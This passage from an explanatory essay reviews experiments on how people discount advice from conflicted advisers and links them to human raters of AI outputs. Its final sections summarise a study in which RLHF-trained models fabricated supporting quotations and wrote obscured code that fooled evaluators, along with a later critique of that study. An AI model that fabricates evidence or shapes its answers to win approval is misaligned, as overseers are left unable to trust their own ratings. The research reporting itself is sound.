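Estimators who read the note discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel the exaggeration. Their advisers' suggestions were $7.68 higher than those of advisers with honest incentives, and their own guesses were $3.93 higher than those of estimators who got the honest advice, so they removed about 49% of the added bias. Telling people the true values in the last three rounds didn't help them do better.

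### Too little compared with what?

The benchmark for the 49% figure is the group with honest incentives. This is a sensible way to define the warranted discount, since someone who knew the average exaggeration would subtract all of it and end up, on average, where the people with honest advisers did. But the same data look different against other benchmarks.

The discount can also be measured against what the conflicted advisers privately believed. Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $6.02 below the advice, more than 80% of the way back to their advisers' private guesses. Some of that drop wasn't due to suspicion, because people tended to underestimate the coins' value. Even estimators with honest advisers guessed $2.27 below the advice.

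The other possible benchmark is the true value of the jars, which averaged $18.16. The estimators who supposedly discounted too little guessed $18.14 on average, because the advisers' exaggeration had roughly offset the general tendency to guess low. Their errors were still the largest of the three groups because their individual guesses varied widely, but a bigger discount would have made their average guess less accurate. Cain acknowledges this problem. To get around it, the researchers also measured errors against the private guesses of advisers with honest incentives, as a stand-in for the judgment of a well-informed, impartial person. On that measure, the average error was $3.41 with honest incentives, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

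A second study avoided the difficulty by using house prices, which people judged more accurately. It had 261 participants and four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and a list of features of each house. Advisers also saw the house's tax valuation and the prices of comparable homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to copy out the disclosure by hand.

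Estimators with conflicted advisers guessed about $221,000 on average when they didn't know about the conflict and $230,000 when they did. Both averages were well above the real prices, so a bigger discount would have helped. The difference between the two averages could be due to chance, but the difference in earnings was statistically significant. Estimators earned 87 cents per house with disclosure, $1.37 without it, and $1.86 when their advisers had an incentive to be honest.

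The next table shows both studies, using Cain's averages. Each row compares a group whose advisers had a conflict of interest with one whose advisers gained from accuracy.

| Study | Did estimators know? | Added to the advice | Added to the guesses | Share of the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | No | $3.68 | $2.60 | 29% |
| Coins | Yes | $7.68 | $3.93 | 49% |
| Houses | No | $31,807 | $18,680 | 41% |
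| Houses | Yes | $50,754 | $25,770 | 49% |

People who knew nothing about the conflict still removed 29% and 41% of the bias, presumably because some of the suggestions looked too high. Disclosure raised both figures to 49%, a gain of only 20 and 8 percentage points, and some of that gain may have come from the advice being more extreme. The match at 49% is striking, but both results come from the same team and the same university.

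### The same advice with and without a warning

In the coin study, estimators who knew about the conflict also got worse advice, so it is hard to isolate the effect of knowing. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the study online with 743 people, using fixed advice taken from the original averages. Participants saw small photographs of jars and competed for a $100 prize. Three of the twelve groups replicated the original groups, and their errors came within 33 cents of the original results. Other groups received new combinations of advice and disclosures.

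| Advice | What participants heard about the adviser | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $9.76 |
| Honest | Gains from accuracy | $3.56 |
| Honest | Nothing | $4.71 |
| Honest | Gains from high guesses | $4.77 |
| Biased | Nothing | $4.85 |
| Very biased | Gains from high guesses | $6.49 |
| Very biased | Gains from high guesses, plus the average size of the bias | $6.95 |

The errors are again measured against the private guesses of advisers with honest incentives. With honest advice, a conflict notice barely changed accuracy compared with no notice (errors of $4.77 and $4.71). People who learned how large the bias typically was did no better on average than people who heard only that there was a conflict. Robertson reports that the information about size did help a good share of participants, so it must have hurt others. If that result holds up, not knowing the size of the bias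 doesn't fully explain people's errors.

Very biased advice was also much better than none. People without an adviser were the most confident group, but they guessed $7.19 on average for jars worth $18.16. Anyone who ignored the adviser because of the conflict of interest would therefore have been left with a worse estimate. Robertson concludes that disclosure is more likely to help where advisers know little more than their clients, because clients then lose little by rejecting the advice.

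Other experiments found even weaker reactions to a warning. Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to factual questions, such as the population of the United States, that were 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the suggestions came from someone trying to push their answers up, some that they came from someone trying to push their answers down, and some that the numbers were random. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings had no detectable effect.

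In a mock trial that Cain also describes, a plaintiff's lawyer asked for damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The judge told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was $15 million with the lower request and $50 million with the higher one. The higher request more than tripled the median award, even though jurors seemed sceptical in choosing the bottom of the range.

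Expertise may not solve the problem either. Robertson describes an experiment by Silverman and colleagues (2010) in which physicians read summaries of research on a new drug. Disclosing the researchers' conflicts of interest had no significant effect on how likely the physicians were to prescribe it. Nobody knows how much the physicians should have discounted the research, so their lack of reaction was not necessarily a mistake.

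### When the adviser can refuse the conflict

Disclosure works better when it changes what advisers do. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) used a grid of 900 dots, some of them filled in. Advisers knew exactly how many were filled, so any exaggeration was deliberate and could be measured against the true count. Advisees saw only nine dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within ten.

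Their first experiment, with 97 pairs, gave advisers no choice about the conflict. They earned $5 if the advisee guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure backfired again:

- Without disclosure, the advice was 29 dots too high on average and the guesses were 14 too high.
- With disclosure, the advice was 92 dots too high and the guesses were 100 too high.

Advisees who knew about the conflict reported less trust in the advice, but on average they did not discount it. Their guesses varied widely, so a few extremely high ones could have raised the average. But *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) also found across six experiments that people can trust advice less after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest and still feel more pressure to follow it.

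In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers chose between earning $5 if the advisee guessed accurately and $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 too high. The $10 option gave them a conflict of interest, and 63% chose it when advisees would not find out, compared with 33% when they would. With disclosure, the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

A third experiment, with 248 pairs, repeated this and added a group of advisers who could decide whether to disclose. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers chose the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was voluntary. About half the advisees in each disclosure group guessed correctly, compared with 30% in the group without disclosure.

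Advisees did not become much better at discounting when disclosure was compulsory. Advisers who accepted the conflict gave advice that was about 145 dots too high, whether or not they had to disclose the conflict. Advisees removed 38% of that excess without disclosure and 36% with compulsory disclosure, though the second figure comes from only 14 pairs. Compulsory disclosure helped mainly because fewer people received biased advice.

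The voluntary group may be an exception. Its conflicted advice was 136 dots too high, but the guesses were only 15 too high, which is close to a full discount. Advisees in this group received an explicit notice if the adviser had chosen not to disclose, so nondisclosure was hard to miss. This evidence is only suggestive because the group had 20 pairs and the guesses varied widely.

Advisers also behave better if the other person can walk away or punish them. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) describes an experiment in which 202 students played a single round as advisers or investors. The investor had to predict a hidden number between 1 and 100. The adviser knew it lay between 26 and 50, so honest advice was 38, but the adviser earned more if the investor's prediction was higher. Investors chose how much of their money to bet on their prediction,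 and an adviser whose investor bet nothing got no bonus. In some sessions, investors could also give up 10 points to fine an adviser 25 points for bad advice.

| | Distance of the advice from 38 | How far investors moved from the advice | Investors' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no fines | 20 | 5 | 22 |
| No disclosure, fines possible | 20 | 8 | 23 |
| Disclosure, no fines | 15 | 6 | 22 |
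| Disclosure, fines possible | 10 | 3 | 14 |

Disclosure alone did not make advisers more biased, perhaps because a suspicious investor could refuse to bet. Without fines, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict refused, compared with none of those who didn't know. Disclosure and fines together halved the bias of the advice. But investors in all four groups stayed close to what the adviser told them, and Church and Kuang call their adjustment "woefully inadequate." Investors didn't know the narrower range, though, so they had little else to go on.

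### Silence, complexity and cheap talk

In these studies, the sender states a number and the receiver decides how much to subtract. Senders can also mislead by leaving things out. In Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure game, receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, but they made this mistake less often after repeated feedback. In the coin study, three rounds of feedback made no difference. The disclosure game is much easier to learn from because the same simple situation recurs and receivers can see what silence usually meant.

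Film studios benefit from a similar mistake, according to research by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo that Sah and Loewenstein cite. Films that studios don't show to critics before release earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't take the missing reviews as a bad sign.

Jin, Luca and Martin later tested a different tactic in *Complex Disclosure*. Senders had to report their number truthfully but could make the report needlessly complicated, for example by turning it into a string of figures to add up. They did so more than half the time and benefited, because receivers made systematic mistakes in working out the number. The researchers' analysis suggests that receivers either didn't ask why a sender would choose complexity or were overconfident about their ability to handle it. A rater with three minutes to check a long answer is in a similar position. True but vague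 claims, like the tenth-ranked college's "top 10", allow the same kind of error.

Receivers in cheap-talk experiments can trust a sender more than theory predicts and still be right to do so. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory. Receivers relied on messages more than the most informative equilibrium allows. But senders were also more truthful than that equilibrium allows, so the full theoretical discount would have been too large. Both sides earned about what the theory predicted.

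The best-known field evidence comes from the stock market, where analysts often work for banks that want business from the companies the analysts cover. Cain cites research showing that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. An investor who understood this would treat a "hold" recommendation as bad news.

*Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compared how large and small traders reacted to stock analysts' recommendations. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders took the words literally, buying after both kinds of "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". Large traders discounted the recommendations even more when the analyst's bank had a business tie to the company.

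So some people learn to adjust for bias in advice, at least when they have money, experience and access to a long public record of past recommendations. The study can't show exactly why small traders didn't. They may not have thought about the analysts' incentives, or learning about them may not have been worth the effort.

### What a second opinion does to the first

A second adviser without a conflict of interest gives people something to compare the first one with. In Robertson's coin study, people who got both very biased advice and honest advice, with both advisers' interests disclosed, had an average error of $2.75, the lowest of any group, including people who got only honest advice.

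Robertson's advisers were simulated, so they couldn't react to having a rival. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, used the dot grid again but with real advisers, who could react. Every advisee knew how the advisers earned money. The first adviser knew the true number of dots and earned more from high guesses. The second earned more from accuracy and could study the whole grid, but didn't know the true number.

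First advisers who knew about the second adviser exaggerated more. Their advice was 173 dots too high on average, compared with 105 for those who worked alone or didn't know about the second adviser. They also said they cared more about their own earnings and less about helping. Even so, 48% of advisees with two advisers guessed correctly, compared with 29% of those with one.

In a second experiment, some advisees had to pay $2 for the second opinion, and 71% did. The first adviser exaggerated more because a second opinion was available, even without knowing whether the advisee would buy it.

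The third experiment varied how much the second adviser knew and how much their opinion cost. An expert adviser knew the true number, while a poorly informed one had seen the grid for only ten seconds.

| Second opinion on offer | Exaggeration by first adviser (dots) | Advisees who guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
| Expert, $3 | 115 | 46% |
| Poorly informed, 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
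| Poorly informed, $3 | 157 | 9% |

First advisers were more honest when a second opinion from an expert was cheap, probably because their exaggeration was likely to be exposed. The other kinds of second opinion were less likely to expose it. In a fourth experiment, with 632 pairs, advisers also exaggerated less if they might lose the advisee's business in later rounds.

In the third experiment, among advisees who heard only from the conflicted first adviser, guesses rose by 0.58 dots for each extra dot in the advice. Among those who also bought a cheap expert opinion, guesses rose by only 0.02 dots, which is indistinguishable from zero. Self-selection may explain part of the difference, because people who trusted the first adviser less were more likely to pay for a second opinion. But in the first experiment, where advisees couldn't choose whether to have a second adviser, those with two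 still trusted the conflicted one less than those with only one did.

Sah and Loewenstein cite a similar result from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). People who saw conflicted advice next to unconflicted advice reported a much lower likelihood of following the conflicted advice than people who saw it alone.

People with two advisers usually gave some weight to the one with a stake in the advice, except when a reliable second source was cheap. In the first experiment, they gave that adviser about half as much weight as the other.

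### How large the shortfall is, and how raters differ

The shortfall varies across studies. People who knew about a conflict removed about half the added bias in the coin and house studies. With the dot grid, one small group removed about a third and another removed none on average. When people could consult a cheap expert, they ignored the conflicted adviser almost completely. The discount seems to depend heavily on whether people have anything better to rely on. Partial discounts are common, but much of the experimental evidence comes from a small circle of researchers using similar guessing games, often with students.

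Paid raters of AI outputs differ from these receivers in ways that could make them discount advice more or less. Participants in the experiments usually lost money, or a chance to earn it, when biased advice misled them. A rater who approves a persuasive wrong answer may lose nothing, and a developer who checks raters against one another won't notice a mistake that they all make. But raters judge far more outputs than participants judged jars or houses. They could learn from experience, as people did in the disclosure game, but only if someone tells them which of the answers they approved were wrong.

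The experiments also made the adjustment unusually simple, because the receiver knew that the adviser wanted a higher number and could correct downward. A rater who learns that a model was trained for approval doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong, or which of two answers has benefited more from the training. If people correct too little when they only have to lower a number, they may well do worse at this harder task, but none of these experiments tested it.

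Human advisers also reacted to disclosure immediately, either by exaggerating more or by declining the conflict of interest. A model that has finished training doesn't change when a rater reads a notice about its incentives, so such a notice should avoid the immediate increase in exaggeration that made disclosure harmful in the coin study. But if the ratings are used for further training, the next version will adapt to whatever still persuades raters who have read the notice.

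## Why do people discount too little, and when do they discount too much?

The coin-jar estimators knew that their advisers gained from high guesses, yet they removed only about half of the added bias. Psychologists have several explanations for this shortfall, and each implies something different about raters. Some depend on how people judge a speaker, while others would apply even to a random number, such as one from a roulette wheel. People also make the opposite error and reject good advice, so it matters when each error is more likely.

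### Inferring belief from an assigned essay

Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain what people say or do by their beliefs and character even when the situation explains it. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's exam answer. Some readers were told that the writer had chosen a side, and others that the exam had required either a defence or a criticism of Castro. All of them estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). A second experiment presented the essay as a draft debating speech, for which the team's adviser had either assigned a side or let the writer choose.

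| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, assigned side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate, assigned side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

The difference in readers' estimates fell by half in both experiments, but it should have vanished if the assigned essays revealed nothing about their writers. Readers understood that the writers had little choice. Those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers in the second experiment first had to write an assigned speech themselves, but this made no clear difference to their estimates.

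Jones and Harris worried that the essays might reveal something real about the writer, such as familiarity with pro-Castro arguments. So in a third experiment, on racial segregation, they gave the speakers a list of arguments to draw on. Listeners still inferred the speakers' attitudes from assigned speeches.

Readers disagreed widely about the assigned pro-Castro exam essay, and their estimates had more than eight times the variance of any other group's. Some apparently took the essay at face value and others almost ignored it, so the average discount of one half may describe few of them. Raters of AI outputs could be just as divided.

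Correspondence bias has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate 28 psychological findings with samples from many countries and a median of about 7,000 people per finding. Only about half replicated. Correspondence bias was one of them, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

A rater may likewise take a confident tone as a sign that the model knows the subject, even if training rewarded the tone itself.

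### Why knowing about the situation isn't enough

Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, argue that several different mistakes produce this bias. They describe four, and each has a plausible counterpart in rating:

- People may not notice the situation. Observers of a mock quiz show thought the quizmasters were cleverer than the contestants, although the quizmasters had written the questions from their own store of obscure knowledge. A rater sees only the answer, and nothing on the screen shows how training shaped it.
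- People may underestimate how powerful the situation is. A rater may know that training rewards approval without realizing how convincing it can make a wrong answer.
- Knowing about the situation can change what people see. In one experiment, people watched a silent film of a woman in an interview. Those who knew beforehand that the topic was sex rated her as a more anxious person than those who thought it was politics. Those who learned the topic afterwards made allowance for it and rated her as less anxious. A rater who expects a persuasive answer might likewise find it more persuasive than it is.
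- People may not have enough attention left to correct their first impression.

The last of these should matter most to raters on a time limit. In a 1988 experiment by Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, people watched a silent video of a nervous woman, with subtitles naming the topics of her conversation. Viewers with nothing else to do took the topics into account, judging her less anxious by nature if she was discussing her sexual fantasies than if she was discussing her hobbies. Viewers who had to memorize words while they watched did not, even when the words were the topics themselves and so kept the explanation for her nervousness in their minds.

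Gilbert and Malone conclude that people form an impression of a speaker quickly and correct it slowly, with effort. A rater checking quotations against a long text has little attention left for how the model was trained. Raters who know about that training, and can even recite it, may therefore change few of their ratings.

The order can also reverse. Krull found in 1993 that people who set out to understand the situation judged it first, and that distraction then made them neglect the person's character. Scopelliti and colleagues found in *Correspondence Bias* that making information about the situation easier to process reduced the bias in the people most prone to it. Both results suggest that how a rating task presents information matters, though neither involved AI.

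### Were the essay readers wrong?

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that the readers reasoned well and that researchers have judged people against the wrong standard. Because some people refuse to write what they are assigned, an essay from someone who complied still reveals something about the writer's views.

Their model adds the influence of the situation, $s$, to the influence of the person's disposition, $d$, to get the probability $a$ that someone acts:

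$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}=s+d.$$

Their example is a museum with a donation jar. Suppose half the visitors are generous ($d=1$) and half are not ($d=-1$). When nobody is watching ($s=0$), 73% of the generous visitors and 27% of the others donate, so 73% of donors are generous. When a stern attendant is watching ($s=1.5$), the donation rates rise to 92% and 62%, so only 60% of donors are generous. A donation made while the attendant watches is weaker evidence of generosity, but it still raises the probability that a visitor is generous from 50% to 60%.

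Walker and colleagues also describe Morris and Larrick's (1995) replication of the Castro study, in which readers estimated how likely supporters and opponents of Castro would be to write such an essay. The readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with these estimates.

But the readers could have reasoned consistently from bad estimates. Both sides cite a 1980 experiment by Sherman, in which students were told to write in favour of a position they would normally oppose. Walker and colleagues point out that fewer than 70% complied, so students could resist the instruction. Gilbert and Malone cite the students who were asked to predict their own behaviour, nearly three quarters of whom thought they would refuse.

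The gap between those figures is large enough to cause a serious error. Suppose 20% of students support Castro and would always write the essay. If 70% of the others would write it too, an assigned pro-Castro essay raises the chance that its writer is a supporter from 20% to 26%. A reader who calculates correctly but thinks only 25% of the others would write it will put that chance at 50%.

The 73% rater in the earlier example makes the same kind of error in estimating how often wrong answers look convincing. If bad estimates are the main problem, giving raters accurate figures should help more than a general warning to be suspicious. However, such figures didn't help on average in Robertson's coin study.

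### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Essay readers had to judge what the writer believed, while raters mostly have to judge whether an answer is right. Raters can often check part of the answer, and then the model's "attitude" doesn't matter. The exam question also fixed which side the writer took. Training for approval doesn't control a model's answers as tightly, because raters catch many errors, and a confident tone may still carry some information about accuracy.

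People may show the correspondence bias towards models too, even though a model isn't a person with a character to infer. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* describes experiments in which people had full information about the situation and its effect on behaviour, so they could avoid the bias with a simple subtraction. They still showed it, even when judging inanimate objects. Part of the error may therefore come from a general difficulty in separating a result from the conditions that produced it.

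### Starting from the message

Anchoring is a simpler explanation that hardly depends on who the sender is. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a rigged wheel in front of participants and asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. They proposed that people start from the number they are shown and adjust too little.

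Jones later explained correspondence bias as anchoring too, with the essay as the starting point. Anchoring also fits the results of Cain and Moore's study, in which students' answers moved towards the suggested figures even when they had been told the figures were random.

If anchoring is the main cause, telling raters about the model's incentives will do little once they have read its answer. Having raters work out their own answer first might do more, because it gives them a different starting point. Anchoring applies most clearly to numerical estimates and scores. A comparison of two answers has no single number to start from, although the answer a rater reads first could have a similar effect.

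### Flattering messages and missing steps

Receivers also make mistakes when they don't ask why the sender chose one message over another, an error that cursed equilibrium describes. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) measured how often people make this error and whether it depends on what they want to be true.

A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a range that had to include it, such as "3, 4 or 5". The receiver earned more for guessing close to the true number. The sender earned more for a high guess in some sessions and for a low guess in others, and the receiver knew which. If the sender wants a high guess, a sceptical receiver would read "3, 4 or 5" as 3, just as a college that calls itself "top 10" is probably ranked tenth.

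The number was a meaningless rank for some receivers and, for others, their own rank among five people in an intelligence test, with 1 as the best. Senders didn't know what the number stood for, so they had no reason to treat the groups differently. The table gives the average scepticism of 200 receivers over ten rounds, where 0 means believing the number is at the end of the range that suits the sender and 1 means being fully sceptical.

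| What the sceptical reading implies | Meaningless rank | Receiver's own test rank |
|---|---|---|
| A rank near 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| A rank near 5 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Receivers were only partly sceptical even when nothing personal was at stake, and those who had solved more puzzles in the test were more sceptical. Scepticism fell by about a fifth when doubt meant accepting a poor test result, but it didn't rise by a statistically significant amount when doubt was flattering.

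The sender in the bottom right cell gained from making receivers think well of themselves, as a sycophantic chatbot does. Receivers doubted this sender least, even though this lost them money. This suggests that the least sceptical raters will be users who rate a chatbot's comments on their own essays or business plans, because they have more pride at stake than a contractor who rates answers to a stranger's questions.

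### Following advice that one distrusts

People sometimes take advice they believe is bad. In the first experiment of *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah and colleagues had people choose between two lotteries with small prizes. The chooser and the adviser could both see the prizes, and 98% of people in a pre-test had preferred lottery A. The adviser, a stranger standing in front of the chooser, won something only if the chooser took lottery B. When the adviser didn't disclose this conflict of interest, 42% of choosers took B, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it, even though disclosure made them trust the advice less.

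The choosers felt that refusing would be awkward once they and the adviser both knew what the adviser stood to lose. Later experiments support this explanation. When the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, 77% took the worse lottery, compared with 43% when a written note disclosed it without the adviser's knowledge. In another experiment, 71% took the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, but 41% did when they could reconsider in private.

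People's choices can therefore make them look more trusting than they are. Most raters work alone with a text, which should remove most, but perhaps not all, of this pressure. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on a different one. The thumbs-up button in a chat window is similar, because users rate the chatbot in its own interface. Today's chatbots are far more humanlike than the computers of the 1990s, so the effect could be larger now, but it could also have faded with familiarity.

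### When people trust advice too little

People often give too little weight to advice, even when the adviser has no stake. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimate and then revised their own. They gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's and lost accuracy as a result. Yaniv and Kleinberger call this egocentric discounting, and suggest that it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. They also found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

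Language models usually give reasons with their answers, which may weaken egocentric discounting. But a rater who has already reached a wrong answer may still mark down a model's correct one, and a single obvious error may make a rater distrust the model's later answers.

People can also overestimate how selfish others are, which Kruger and Gilovich (1999) call naive cynicism. They asked married people to judge how responsible each spouse was for good and bad things in the marriage, and to predict their spouse's answers. People expected their spouses to claim credit and avoid blame, but the spouses' answers showed little of this pattern. Gilbert and Malone describe a related mistake from an older experiment, in which supervisors gave their own monitoring too much credit for a worker's honest performance. By analogy, a rater could dismiss a model's sound argument as merely a product of training.

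Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, studied good advice from people with a conflict of interest. Over six experiments with 1,766 participants, disclosing the conflict lowered people's opinion of the adviser's character and made them more inclined to switch to someone else, even when they had all the information they needed to see that the advice was good. If the adviser had recommended something against their own interest, disclosure also had a positive effect on trust, and the overall result depended on which effect was stronger.

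Sah and Feiler attribute the penalty to correspondence bias, since people treat a conflict of interest as a sign of bad character even when it comes with the job. The penalty shrank when participants learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. So the bias that makes people think an assigned essay reflects its writer's views can also make them distrust an honest adviser. But these experiments measured trust and the wish to change advisers, and someone who wants a new adviser may still follow the old one's advice.

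A model doesn't control its incentives, so raters might penalize it less for them or penalize the developer instead. The extra trust people give to advice that goes against the adviser's own interest is more worrying. A model that admits a mistake or disagrees with the user seems to be giving something up, and raters may trust it more for that. If they do, training can teach a model to sound candid.

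*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) makes the broadest case that people are not gullible. It argues that if people believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since human communication has survived, people must have ways to protect themselves. They check whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) adds that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that people err more often by rejecting true information than by accepting false information.

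This is a good reason to doubt that fluent text can make raters believe whatever it says, but it is less reassuring about approval training. The defences that Sperber and colleagues describe work best when the listener suffers from being wrong and can hold the speaker to account later. Both conditions may fail for a paid rater. Checking a message against prior beliefs also misses errors that fit those beliefs, which are the errors that training leaves in place.

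### Which error to expect

How much raters discount a message depends a lot on whether they have an independent view. Those who don't tend to rely on the message too much, as the estimators did after ten seconds with the jar. Those who have already formed an opinion are more likely to give the message too little weight if it disagrees with them. A time limit makes raters more likely to discount too little because it leaves them no attention for correction. A conspicuous conflict of interest or a recent mistake makes them more likely to discount too much.

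The same person can discount both too little and too much, accepting a wrong answer that agrees with them and rejecting a right one that doesn't. Their average level of trust might look reasonable, but if they compared the two answers, they would prefer the wrong one, and a reward model trained on such comparisons would learn to score agreement highly.

It is hard to say whether people more often discount too little or too much in practice. Gilbert and Malone warn that psychologists choose situations whose power people will underestimate, because those make for interesting experiments. Such experiments can show that people make an error, but not how often they make it. The same caution applies to experiments on cynicism.

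### Do people think AI has motives?

Many of these explanations assume that the receiver believes the sender has interests. There is little direct evidence on what motives raters attribute to language models. The closest evidence comes from marketing. *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared offers from human and AI sales agents. People responded better to a disappointing offer if it came from an AI, and to a generous offer if it came from a person. They inferred that the AI had weaker intentions, so they resented it less for a bad deal and gave it less credit for a good one.

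If raters think the same way, they may not look for self-interest in an AI's answer. The model would then avoid the penalty that human advisers face for a conflict of interest, but raters would also lose the usual cue to discount. They might instead suspect that the company behind the model wants to sell something. That suspicion would help them judge a product recommendation but would hardly help them catch a subtle error in a proof or a program.

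Raters can correct for a model's training without assuming it has a motive, just as they can correct for a faulty bathroom scale. But the experiments with inanimate objects suggest that people may fail to correct for an error even when they know its size.

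## Does training for approval make wrong outputs more convincing?

In most of the studies so far, the senders were people. To test approval training directly, researchers need people to judge a model's answers before and after the training, on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran such a test, and it is still the main evidence that RLHF can make a model's mistakes harder to catch. A later re-examination found serious problems in how they had trained the question-answering models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary RLHF.

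### Judging a model before and after RLHF

The experiment had two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem.

The question-answering model was a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, first trained to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study. The programming model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, first trained to imitate reference solutions. The researchers then trained both with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For question answering, they separately tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the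 two simplest tests.

The researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork to evaluate the arguments, gave each ten practice arguments, and kept 35 of the evaluators. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. To evaluate the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering. This screening should have made the evaluators harder to fool than typical raters.

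The evaluators judged outputs from both versions of each model on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for an argument and ten for a program. They stated their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Evaluators earned $3 for a right verdict on an argument and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers judging programs earned $9 for a fully confident right verdict and $1 for a fully confident wrong one. Evaluators therefore earned less when a wrong output convinced them. They never judged the same question twice, and they didn't know which version of the model had written an output.

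| Before → after RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues compared false positives only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase.

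The evaluators' overall error rate rose, and with the task-specific reward they were wrong more than half the time. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain this either. The question-answering models were right about half the time, so if evaluators had approved right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, they would have made fewer mistakes on the right answers and more on the wrong ones, and their overall error rate would have stayed the same.

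Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question-answering settings, and for nine of the ten programmers. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, since programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### What the trained models did differently

Both versions of the question-answering model fabricated evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's fabrications more convincing. One question asked what would happen if funds moved towards open-access journals. The trained model gave the wrong answer, that publishers would gain, and supported it with quotations full of figures, including a supposed $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. The trained model's arguments also supported the same answer throughout, whereas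 the original model's sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. It made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's version passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its clear layout made the error easy for evaluators to find. The trained model's version passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

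Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which rewarded only correct answers and fully working programs. They had people judge these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. The question-answering model's arguments stayed unconvincing because training didn't reward convincing ones, and evaluators often chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

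### The reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and re-ran part of the training. They found that the reward for question answering was much more flawed than a reader of the original paper would have guessed.

During reinforcement learning, both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore score how plausible the argument sounded, but couldn't check whether the story supported it.

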